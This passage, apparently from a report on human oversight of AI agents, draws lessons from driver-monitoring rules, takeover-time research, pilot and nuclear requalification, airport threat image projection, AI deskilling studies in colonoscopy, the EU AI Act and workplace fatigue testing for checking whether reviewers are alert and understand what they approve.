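Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, goes further than the law. Its *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives up to 25 points for monitoring the driver, compared with two under the 2023 rules. The protocol defines several driver states that a car can earn points for detecting. The *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) recommends how often the car should detect these states and how rarely it should raise a false alert. These figures are indicative, and a car does not fail by missing them.

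| State | Definition | Share detected | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | Looking away from the road for 3 to 4 seconds | 60% to 80% | 1 in 20 hours |
| Short distractions | Glances away adding up to 10 seconds within 30 | 60% | 1 in 20 hours |
| Drowsiness | KSS above 7, or an equivalent | 40% | 1 in 2 hours |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | 40% | 1 in 100 hours |
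| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more | 40% | 1 in 200 hours |
| Unresponsive | Eyes closed for 6 seconds or more, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning | 60% | 1 in 1,000 hours |

Even with these limits, most drowsiness warnings could be false. Suppose a driver becomes drowsy once in every 20 hours at the wheel. Over 50 hours, a system that just met the recommendations would give one correct warning and 25 false ones, so only 4% of its warnings would be correct. For a lorry driver who became drowsy once every two hours at night, 29% would be correct.

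Euro NCAP accepts false drowsiness warnings 500 times as often as false judgements that the driver is unresponsive. A false warning briefly annoys the driver, but a car that wrongly judges the driver unresponsive could stop on a motorway. The difference fits the rule that a check should be harder to fail when failing it has worse consequences.

Cars also earn points if their collision warning or automatic brakes act at least 200 milliseconds sooner than usual when the driver is distracted or impaired. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 5.6 metres in that time. Similarly, when a reviewer is tired, an employer could add an extra safeguard to the agent's riskier steps instead of sending the reviewer home.

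Euro NCAP expects the monitoring to work for drivers aged 16 to 80, for all skin tones, and for people with beards or face masks. When dark sunglasses or a low hat stop it from working, the car must tell the driver within ten seconds, so that a system that cannot monitor drivers does not treat them all as fit. Euro NCAP staff also drive each car on the road, and the organization's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) lets them withhold points for a feature that drivers find seriously hard to accept.

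### Deciding that a driver is available

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate the car on motorway-type roads. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes automated lane keeping as one of the first commercial systems that let a driver safely hand over control to the car. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the top speed to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021).

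While the system drives, the person does not have to watch the road but must stay able to take over. The car checks that the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened. It also checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, open eyes, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of a control that only the driver can reach. If the car has not detected at least two different signs within the last 30 seconds, it must treat the driver as unavailable, even if the only problem is that its sensors can't detect them.

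Requiring two signs that the driver is available makes the check harder to fool. Deans and colleagues report that earlier systems that sensed the pull of a driver's hands on the steering wheel sometimes accepted a weight hung from the wheel instead. But the regulation doesn't specify how reliably a car must detect whether the driver is available. The manufacturer only has to convince the approval authority that its method works, so buyers can't know how many sleeping drivers a given car would miss.

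The signs are also weak evidence that a driver is ready to take over. A driver who has just woken up or is absorbed in a film can still blink and turn their head. The car therefore confirms that the driver, its escalation target, is reachable and probably awake, but not that the driver knows what the traffic is doing.

### The request to take over, and the stop

As soon as the driver seems unavailable, the car gives a distinctive warning. If the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, the car must ask them to take over. It makes the same request when it approaches the end of the motorway or meets another situation it can't handle. Any film on the car's own screen stops when the request begins. Within four seconds, the request must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat.

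The system keeps driving during a takeover request. To take over, the driver has to grip the steering wheel, and the car must confirm that the driver is looking at the road or mirrors or has turned their head towards the driving task. The driver can also override the system at any time, for example by steering firmly.

If the driver does not take over, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally at least ten seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, braking at no more than about 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it can start the manoeuvre immediately.

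The table follows a driver who falls asleep just after the car detects two good signs. It assumes the car waits as long as the regulation allows before asking the driver to take over, then begins to stop as soon as the regulation permits.

| Event | Time since the driver fell asleep |
|---|---|
| The last signs of availability expire, and the car gives a warning | 30 seconds |
| The car asks the driver to take over | 45 seconds |
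| The car begins to slow down | 55 seconds |
| The car stops, if it was travelling at 130 km/h | About 64 seconds |

At that speed, the car would travel about two kilometres with a sleeping driver before it began to brake. This is acceptable only because the system can still drive. In an emergency that the system can't handle, the driver may have much less time.

Stopping can also be dangerous, since other drivers may not expect a stationary car in a motorway lane. Euro NCAP gives points for a similar emergency function that begins within five seconds of the final warning phase. The car may stop in its own lane, or move to a slower lane or the hard shoulder.

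### Hands on the wheel before an understanding of the road

Most people can take hold of a steering wheel well within ten seconds. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. Many of those studies used urgent situations, which make people react faster.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulated automated car to take over at intervals, with no danger ahead. The median response took about 4.6 seconds when drivers had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they were reading. The slowest took more than 20 seconds in both conditions. A car that began to stop after ten seconds would sometimes have done so while the driver was still preparing to take over.

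Touching the controls shows only that the driver has responded. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured people's understanding of traffic directly. They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and judge how fast each had been going compared with their own. People placed the cars more accurately after longer scenes, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

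A driver who takes over after three seconds may therefore know roughly where the other cars are but not which of them is closing in. Participants in the experiment watched a screen and did not steer, so real drivers could be faster or slower. *Transition to manual* (2014), a simulator study by Natasha Merat, Hamish Jamson and colleagues, also found a delay. Drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. They did better when it switched off at regular, predictable times than when it switched off because they had looked away.

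Tiredness adds to both delays. Tobias Vogelpohl, Matthias Kühn and colleagues (2019), in *Asleep at the automated wheel*, tested 60 drivers in a simulator, some short of sleep and some tired only by the long drive. People in the automated car looked tired after 15 to 35 minutes, and several closed their eyes for long periods. Among people who drove themselves, only those short of sleep showed similar signs, after about 40 minutes. When the car signalled a takeover, sleep-deprived drivers took 3.2 seconds on average to switch off the automation, compared with 2.4 seconds for those tired only by the drive. About 30% of the sleep-deprived group accounted for the difference.

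A delay of less than a second hardly matters if the car gives ten seconds' notice. A bigger concern is that people who had been using the automation took longer to look at the speedometer than people who had been driving all along. They were also more likely to stay behind a braking car rather than overtake it. That may have been sensible caution, or they may not have known whether the next lane was free.

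This suggests that when an AI system escalates a decision, it should separately time how long the person takes to respond and how long they take to understand the situation. The engineer who approved the deletion after eight seconds had responded, much like a driver who puts a hand on the wheel. Eight seconds is about long enough for a driver to take in the positions of nearby cars, but it is too short for anyone to read a migration plan and check a backup.

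### Looking without understanding

Cars that check a driver's gaze seem to offer a partial answer, since someone who is looking at the road has at least a chance to understand it. The best evidence against relying on gaze comes from a test-track study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), in which Trent Victor, Emma Tivesten and colleagues had people supervise a car that drove itself very reliably. The researchers reminded them to watch the road and told some of them what the system could not do. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a large rubbish bag.

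The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking straight at it. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had not realized they needed to act, probably because they expected the car to handle the obstacle.

Supporters of gaze monitoring can fairly reply that it was never meant to prove understanding. It catches people who are looking at a phone or have their eyes closed, who would be in even more danger. The takeover request in Regulation 157 also addresses the mistake these drivers made. They had to work out for themselves that the automation would fail, whereas a driver who receives a request knows that the car is about to stop driving. However, the request gives the driver no information about the traffic.

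An engineer who reviews an agent's work without being asked for a decision is much like the drivers on the test track. After hundreds of correct steps, the engineer may look at a wrong database name and assume that the agent has a reason for it. An eye tracker would not catch this, because the engineer's eye movements would look like those of a careful reader.

### What most AI escalations lack

Regulation 157 requires the car to treat the driver as unavailable unless it has evidence from the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. An agent that pages whoever is on the rota assumes that person is available. The rota shows who should be available, and it may be days old by the time the page goes out.

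The car also looks for this evidence before it needs the driver. If the driver dozes off on an empty stretch of road, the car detects it then, before it reaches a situation it can't handle. An agent in the middle of a long task could likewise detect at midnight that nobody is awake to approve a deletion planned for 4 a.m., and reorder its work.

During a takeover request, responsibility stays with the car until the driver has taken hold of the wheel and looked up. An ordinary approval prompt transfers responsibility when the person clicks, even if they haven't opened the plan. The car's designers also had to decide in advance what the car does if the driver doesn't respond. Many AI agents just wait, which can be harmless before a deletion but dangerous halfway through one, so they need a planned fallback too.

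A driver who looks up sees the road itself, so ten more seconds of looking will help. An agent can't give an engineer that direct view, so the extra time will help only if the agent's description of its work is accurate and the engineer knows enough to question it.

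## Checking qualification, authority and grasp of the case

An engineer can be awake and still not know enough to question what an agent has written. A certificate shows only that the engineer knew enough on the day of the exam. Skills fade, so airlines and nuclear plants put expiry dates on qualifications.

### Recent practice and repeated exams

Under US Federal Aviation Administration rules, a pilot can carry passengers only after making three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. To fly in cloud, the pilot must also have flown six instrument approaches in the previous six months. Airline captains must pass a proficiency check every 12 months, and must have passed a check or completed simulator training in the previous six months.

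Counting a pilot's landings is easy, but it can miss the skill that has faded. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A company that counts how many requests a reviewer approved last month could miss faded skills in the same way, since clicking "approve" takes no practice.

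US nuclear plants check operators through both exams and recent practice. *Subpart F* of the online federal code (eCFR) requires control-room operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under a licensed operator's direction before they return to the controls. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and every shift-handover procedure.

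Operators must also requalify through programmes that last no more than 24 months. Each programme includes a written exam, and operators take a practical test every calendar year. They must practise some situations annually, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and can use a simulator for those that would be unsafe to create. They get almost no practice at these situations on ordinary shifts. The newer licensing rules in Part 53 of the eCFR set the same 24-month limit.

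When the NRC sets the written exam itself, the pass mark is 80%. An operator who fails must have further training and pass a new exam. Under the NRC's inspection manual, *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), inspectors also record a performance deficiency if more than 20% of operators or crews fail, and a failure rate of 50% or more can lead them to examine the plant's whole training programme. They check that the plant has not reused too many questions, because crews sit the exam in different weeks and could share the answers.

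A company that employs people to review an AI agent's requests could copy most of this. Reviewers would practise on rare, dangerous requests in a copy of the real system, and if many failed, the company would look at the training before blaming them. The 24-month interval would be harder to copy. Nuclear operators must keep up with changes to their plant's design and procedures, but a company may replace the model behind an agent several times in two years. A reviewer's knowledge of how the agent tends to fail could be out of date long before the next exam.

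A nuclear licence also establishes what its holder has the authority to do. It covers one facility and the controls listed on the licence, and the holder can't transfer it to anyone else. Software companies tend to keep training records in one system and access permissions in another, so an engineer may have permission to delete customer records without having learned how to check a backup. An agent can check both systems in less than a second before it pages anyone.

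### Planting threats in real work

Airport X-ray machines can test screeners without warning, using a method called threat image projection. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. If screeners raise the alarm in time, they see a message that the threat was fictitious. If they let the bag through, they see a message that they missed it. If they raise the alarm on a bag with no planted image, they see a message that the suspicious object is real, and staff can search the bag.

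The software records every hit and miss, so an airport can see what share of threats each screener catches and which kinds they overlook. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger found that it takes a lot of data to judge one screener reliably from these scores. If a screener catches 32 of 40 planted threats in a month, or 80%, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. With 400 threats caught at the same rate, it falls to about four.

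Hofer and Schwaninger also warn that some images are harder than others. A knife is difficult to recognise edge-on or behind a laptop, so two screeners can get different scores because one had harder bags. The library also has to be large, or screeners will learn to recognise the pictures. Under EU aviation security rules, this method counts as recurrent training only if the library has at least 6,000 images.

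False alarms are harder to score, because a screener who stops a bag with no planted threat may have had a good reason. A screener who stops half of all bags will also catch nearly all the planted threats. The scores also can't measure how well a screener would spot a kind of weapon that is not in the library.

Planted threats may improve performance as well as measure it. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images (*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, 2005). They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Real bombs are far rarer than that, so planted ones give screeners a reason to keep looking.

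A company could do the same with an AI agent's requests, planting fake, faulty requests in everyday work as well as in a validation trial. The software would have to make sure that a fake never runs, even if the reviewer approves it. A reviewer with ten requests a day, one in 20 of them fake, would see about 110 fakes a year, enough to measure an 80% detection rate to within about seven or eight percentage points. However, reviewers might dismiss a real emergency as another test, and most engineers would resent being woken at 4 a.m. for a fake.

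### Whether people lose skills by using AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

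Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a relative drop of about a fifth. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The later group of patients had a higher share of men, 45% compared with 38%, and men are more likely to have adenomas, so doctors should have found more. The later patients were also slightly younger, which would have contributed to the drop. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later group.

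In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, argues that other differences between the patients probably remained. She also notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel while withdrawing the instrument, which can strongly affect how much they find. It is also unclear how serious the missed growths were. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after, but that comparison is based on only about 90 growths.

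*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same thing. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

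| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the software. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the period with the software than before it. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12% rise, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely among them, although the two studies counted different types of growth.

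Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. If so, the Polish study is the better guide for AI agents, because a reviewer who decides an unusual case alone will have relied on the agent all week.

A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years. As in Poland, doctors worked both with and without it, but their detection rate without it did not fall, and those who already found many adenomas improved. However, doctors could have got better through practice over three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the software.

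The Japanese doctors' findings are also disputed. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that the doctors found significantly more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggest that the software may draw attention to trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team report 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. They think an unmeasured difference between the patients is a more likely explanation, because the cancers averaged about 2 cm across and a doctor would hardly need software to see them. If Henry and East are right, someone reviewing an agent's work might similarly check every line the agent has highlighted and miss a serious fault elsewhere.

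The colonoscopy studies show that skill loss is possible, but not that it is usual. An average is also a poor guide to any one person. In Norway, three of the six experienced doctors found fewer polyps after AI than before, and three found more. Much of that could be chance. A hospital would need about 825 examinations before AI and 825 after to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28.4% to 22.4% in a single doctor's detection rate. Few of the Norwegian doctors did even 300 in any phase.

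An employer therefore can't wait for a decline to show up in a reviewer's ordinary results. Tests on cases with known answers would reveal it sooner, provided reviewers take them without the agent's help. Regular work without the agent might also preserve the skill, but none of these studies tested that.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between two parties. The European Commission's *Article 14* applies to providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems. They must design each system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, interpret, reject or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The design must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

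The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act sets no exam, pass mark or interval for retraining. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether they know anything about the system.

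The AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias may not change much. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A reviewer who understands automation bias can still approve the fortieth request of the afternoon without reading it if the employer allows only 30 seconds for each.

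When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation softened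 a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Neither article requires anyone to check an overseer's state at the moment of a decision. The wording of Article 26 doesn't clearly forbid a trained reviewer with full authority from approving a loan refusal after two hours' sleep. A lawyer could argue that people can't "effectively" oversee a system while exhausted, or that rest is part of the necessary support. The Commission's guidelines on both articles could settle the point. US nuclear rules are more explicit. They set alcohol limits, forbid operators to work under the influence of illegal drugs or any medicine that could impair performance, and require a medical examination every two years.

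The Act would probably not cover the engineer's 4 a.m. deletion, since moving a company's database is not normally a high-risk use. Most employers who want their reviewers to understand what they approve will have to make sure they do, without relying on the Act.

### Asking the person about the case

Training records can't show whether a reviewer has understood the request on the screen. Before accepting an approval, the software could check this by having the reviewer restate the decision, answer a question about the file, or predict what will happen if the decision turns out to be wrong.

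Hospitals have tried the simplest check, which is asking staff to confirm which patient an order is for. *Understanding and Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders* (2013), by Jason Adelman, Gary Kalkut and colleagues, reports a trial that randomly assigned more than 4,000 doctors and other staff to different ordering screens. One screen showed the patient's identity and asked for a click to confirm it. Another made staff type the patient's initials, sex and age. Compared with the ordinary screen, clicking cut the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% and typing by 41%. Clicking added about half a second to an order and typing about 6.6 seconds.

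The researchers counted an error when someone cancelled an order within ten minutes and then placed it for another patient. This measure misses every mistake nobody noticed, which may include the worst ones. Still, the comparison was randomised and is good evidence that making people produce an answer works better than asking them to confirm one.

Restating also catches errors in communication. Joan Barenfanger, Robert Sautter and colleagues had hospital laboratories ask whoever took an urgent result by phone to repeat it back, and found 29 mistakes in 822 calls (*Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information*, 2004). But repeating a result doesn't show that someone understands it, since a person can repeat a potassium level correctly without knowing that it is dangerous.

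Asking a person about a detail in the file can draw their attention to the part that matters. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Cristian Bravo-Lillo, Saranga Komanduri and colleagues repeatedly showed people the same kind of dialog box until they were used to dismissing it. The researchers then put critical information in a field that had never mattered before. People whose dialog had forced them to engage with that field, for example by typing out its contents, were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people with an ordinary dialog.

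Prompts can also make people less ready to accept bad advice from AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose ingredients to make meals healthier, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw the AI's suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting, or asking for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, though they still followed some. People tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, so a company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction may choose the worst one.

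Evidence for asking people to predict a consequence is more indirect. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. A reviewer who has to write what will happen after a deletion may likewise discover a gap in their understanding. The experiment did not measure whether people then made better decisions.

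A prompt that works may lose some of its effect over time. Robert Green and colleagues tested a screen that made emergency department doctors wait 2.5 seconds and confirm the patient's identity (*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, 2015). Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% at first and were still about 25% below the original rate two years later. This is encouraging for a short identity check, but reviewers may tire sooner of questions that take a minute to answer.

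### A payment, worked through

Suppose an agent that handles invoices asks a finance manager to approve a payment of £48,600 to a printing company. The agent's summary correctly states that the invoice matches the purchase order. But the supplier's bank details changed three days ago after an email, and nobody phoned the supplier to confirm the change. Fraudsters often send such emails. The software could ask the manager any of these questions.

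| Question | Correct answer | How to answer without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Whom are you paying, how much, and into which account? | The printing company, £48,600, the account ending 2291 | Copy it from the agent's summary |
| When did the supplier's bank details last change, and who confirmed the change? | Three days ago, and nobody | Look it up without thinking about what it means |
| If the account belongs to someone else, what could we recover tomorrow? | Possibly nothing | Give the same answer for every payment |

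Restating the payment would catch a manager who had confused two suppliers, but it would not reveal the fraud. The question about bank details probably would, because the manager has to open the supplier's record to answer it and will find that nobody confirmed the change. Asking for the invoice date would also make the manager open a file, but they would learn nothing useful from it. If a manager had noticed the change, the question about recovery might lead them to phone before paying.

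The correct answers should come from the accounting system, not from the agent. If an agent that has misread the file also writes the question and marks the answer, a manager who repeats its mistake will pass and one who has read the file properly will fail. Multiple-choice questions are easy to guess. With four options, a manager who hasn't opened the file will get one question right 25% of the time and two in a row about 6% of the time.

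The company also has to decide which payments to ask the manager about. Suppose it makes 2,000 payments a year of about this size to suppliers with new bank details, and four are fraudulent. If the question raises the share of frauds the manager catches from 50% to 70%, it prevents another 0.8 frauds a year, saving about £39,000. At 45 seconds each, the questions take 25 hours. Asking about all 50,000 of the company's invoices would take 625 hours, and the manager would soon answer without thinking.

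Once the company knows that unconfirmed bank details are a warning sign, however, it may not need the question. The software could refuse to pay until someone has phoned the supplier on a number already on file. A fixed rule is better wherever designers can foresee the fault and a program can detect it. Questions are more useful when the facts are in the file but someone has to judge what they mean, such as whether a supplier's explanation for doubling its price is believable. A correct answer is also hardest to define in advance in those cases.

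## Getting people to take the check honestly

Any of these checks can fail in practice if people skip it, rush it or cheat. An engineer who expects to lose a night's pay for a bad score has a reason to do so. Laboratory studies rarely reveal this problem because their volunteers lose nothing by reacting slowly.

### How many tests people actually take

PHI Health, the air ambulance company, told its staff to test themselves, unsupervised, at the start and end of every shift. Mollicone and colleagues had 56,947 usable tests from the start of shifts but only 31,608 from the end. So at least 25,000 end-of-shift tests were missing, and more if staff also skipped some at the start. Discarded tests explain little of the gap, since there were only about 5,200.

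The missing tests matter most if tired people were the most likely to skip them. Staff failed about as often at the end of a shift as at the start, which is surprising because many nurses and paramedics had just worked 24 hours. They may have slept between calls, since every base has beds, or the most tired may have gone straight home without taking the test.

Truck drivers seem to have taken roughly nine in ten of their tests in a government study that paid them. FMCSA, the US trucking regulator, had drivers take a three-minute reaction test on a smartphone three times a day for up to five months, including days off. With diaries and self-ratings, this took about 25 minutes of each working day. Researchers phoned every week to ask about gaps in the data. Of the 235 drivers who contributed data, 181 (77%) completed all five months. The U.S. Department of Transportation counted more than 75,000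 tests, while three tests on each of the 26,964 days in the data would make about 81,000. Staff who get no extra pay for the test and could lose a shift by failing it would probably take a smaller share.

Time is a common obstacle. *Implementation of a psychomotor vigilance test*, a study of oil and gas truckers, cut the test from ten minutes to three after a pilot study, to suit the drivers' schedules. Gilliland and Schlegel suggest that testing could take 5 to 15 minutes of a working day, which adds up to 18 to 55 hours per person over 220 days.

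People seem more willing to take the test as part of a medical examination. *Use of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test in Fitness for Work Assessments* (Lerman, Mollicone and Coats, 2017) describes a trial at two petrochemical plants, where clinicians added the ten-minute version to routine fitness examinations. Steven Lerman, a doctor at ExxonMobil, gives more detail in a conference summary, *Use of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) in Fitness For Work Assessments*. The test added 21 minutes to each of 95 examinations. When the software worked, both employees and clinic staff liked the test. It flagged three people whose impairment the usual examination had missed. Two returned to their jobs within days, and the third, who had serious undiagnosed illnesses, returned after several weeks of treatment.

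The setting was favourable because the employees already had to attend an examination every two years, and a clinician handled the result instead of a supervisor. The published paper also reports that people judged fit made far fewer errors than people judged unfit or fit only for limited work. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because the clinicians saw the test scores before deciding.

### What workers and employers object to

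Stroer, Carlsen and colleagues (2022) reviewed 15 commercial products for the National Safety Council, a US non-profit, in *Impairment Detection Technology & Workplace Safety*. Transport, mining and construction companies are among the main buyers. In a 2021 council survey, 16% of employers said they used some kind of impairment detection technology. Employers most often named purchase cost, employee distrust and employee compliance as barriers.

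The companies that sell the products described different obstacles for their customers. Employees' resistance to change made up 20.6% of their answers, lack of management support 17.7%, and lack of union support and employee discomfort 11.8% each. Those percentages fit a total of 34 answers, which would mean these obstacles were given seven, six, four and four times, so a few more replies could easily change the order. Stroer and colleagues disclose that one contributor held stock in Predictive Safety, which makes one of the 15 products, and that the council had invested in a study using another of the products.

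Truck drivers are especially hostile to cameras that film them. Bulk Transporter's *ATRI identifies ways carriers can improve driver-facing camera approval* reports a survey by the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI) in which drivers who already had such cameras gave them an average approval score of 2.24 out of 10. Women rated the protection of their privacy 34% lower than men did, and several complained of voyeurism and unwanted comments about their appearance.

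Drivers' approval of driver-facing cameras varies with the employer's rules. In Leslie (2024), *Industry Use and Perspectives on Driver-Facing Cameras*, approval was 22% higher for cameras that save footage only around an event, such as hard braking, than for cameras that record continuously. The American Transportation Research Institute's *Highlighted Research* reports an 87% increase in approval when companies used the footage for specific preventive safety measures, but that increase would still bring the average score to only about 4.2 out of 10. Companies that use footage this way may also treat drivers better in general, so changing the policy alone might raise approval by less.

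Drivers may object less to a device that watches the truck than to one that watches them. In *Pilot Test of Fatigue Management Technologies* (2005), Dinges, Maislin and colleagues had 38 Canadian and US truckers drive for two weeks while several devices recorded silently, then for two weeks while the devices gave feedback. Of the alertness monitors, the drivers rated a lane-tracking camera highest, a sleep-tracking wristwatch in the middle and a camera aimed at their eyes lowest. The eye camera worked only in dim light, which may have contributed to its low rating. Most drivers said they could use the reaction test as a personal check if it were shorter than ten minutes.

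Emergency medical workers were cautious about a more invasive system that tracks fatigue and stimulates the nervous system to counter it. Half of the 20 people interviewed for *Neuroethical considerations and attitudes about neurostimulation as a fatigue countermeasure* found it acceptable overall. Some wanted training first and did not want employers to make it compulsory.

### Gaming and spoiling the test

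Someone who responds slowly on purpose while the employer records a baseline can later pass the check after a night without sleep. Suppose an engineer normally reacts in 250 ms, a speed of 4.0 responses per second, but takes 300 ms during the baseline tests, a speed of 3.3. The employer fails anyone whose speed is more than 10% below their baseline, so the false baseline lowers the engineer's pass mark from 3.6 to 3.0. A night without sleep would lower the engineer's speed to about 3.3, which is still high enough to pass.

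Athletes have the same incentive, because a poor baseline on a concussion test can get them back on the field sooner after a head injury. In *Neuropsychological Testing for Sports-Related Concussion* (2012), Kristi Erdal asked 75 student athletes to score worse than before on a widely used concussion test without triggering its built-in checks for cheating. Eight of them (11%) succeeded. The checks flagged most of the others, but these students were following instructions and had no reason to practise.

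The table gives the signs an employer could look for in the data.

| What the person does | Sign in the data | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a slow baseline | Later scores are nearly always better than the baseline, and even the fastest baseline responses are slow | Use many ordinary days for the baseline, and add one limit for everyone |
| Makes a short burst of effort | A quick start, then more lapses or false starts near the end | A longer test, or a second one later in the shift |
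| Practises | Scores keep improving after the first few attempts | Let everyone practise before the baseline, and vary the questions |
| Sends someone else | Speed and steadiness suddenly change, or resemble a colleague's | Supervise the test, or check a face or fingerprint |
| Skips the test | Gaps cluster on busy nights and at the end of shifts | Set aside paid time, and follow up each gap |
| Spoils the test | Long runs of false starts, or no responses | Allow one repeat, then have someone speak to the person |

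Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A new phone may make someone's scores faster overnight, and a crew that skipped its tests may have been treating a patient. The signs are therefore reasons to ask what happened, but poor grounds for discipline on their own.

A burst of effort isn't really cheating, since the instructions are to respond as quickly as possible. Gilliland and Schlegel point out that people pace themselves at work but can make a full effort on a short test. Someone distressed by a family problem might put it aside for three minutes, pass, and then think about it for the rest of a monotonous shift.

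Practice affects scores less on the psychomotor vigilance test than on tests of comparing shapes or tracking a target. Gilliland and Schlegel foresaw in 1993 that employees with programming skills might copy these tests and practise at home. Practising after the baseline is recorded can make a tired person look rested, though practising beforehand does little harm. Their review also describes anecdotal cases of people scoring better than usual when something should have impaired them, so an employer should look into sudden improvements too.

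Someone woken at home at 4 a.m. could hand the phone to a partner to take the test. Scores alone would show this only if the partner's reactions were noticeably different from that person's. A face or fingerprint check is more reliable, but it collects more personal data from people who may already dislike the test.

People can avoid failing a test by spoiling it. PHI Health's researchers left poor-quality tests out of their failure rate, which made sense for their analysis. But if an employer ignored such tests, an engineer who was doing badly could tap the screen repeatedly and get no result instead of a failing one.

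### What happens to a person who fails

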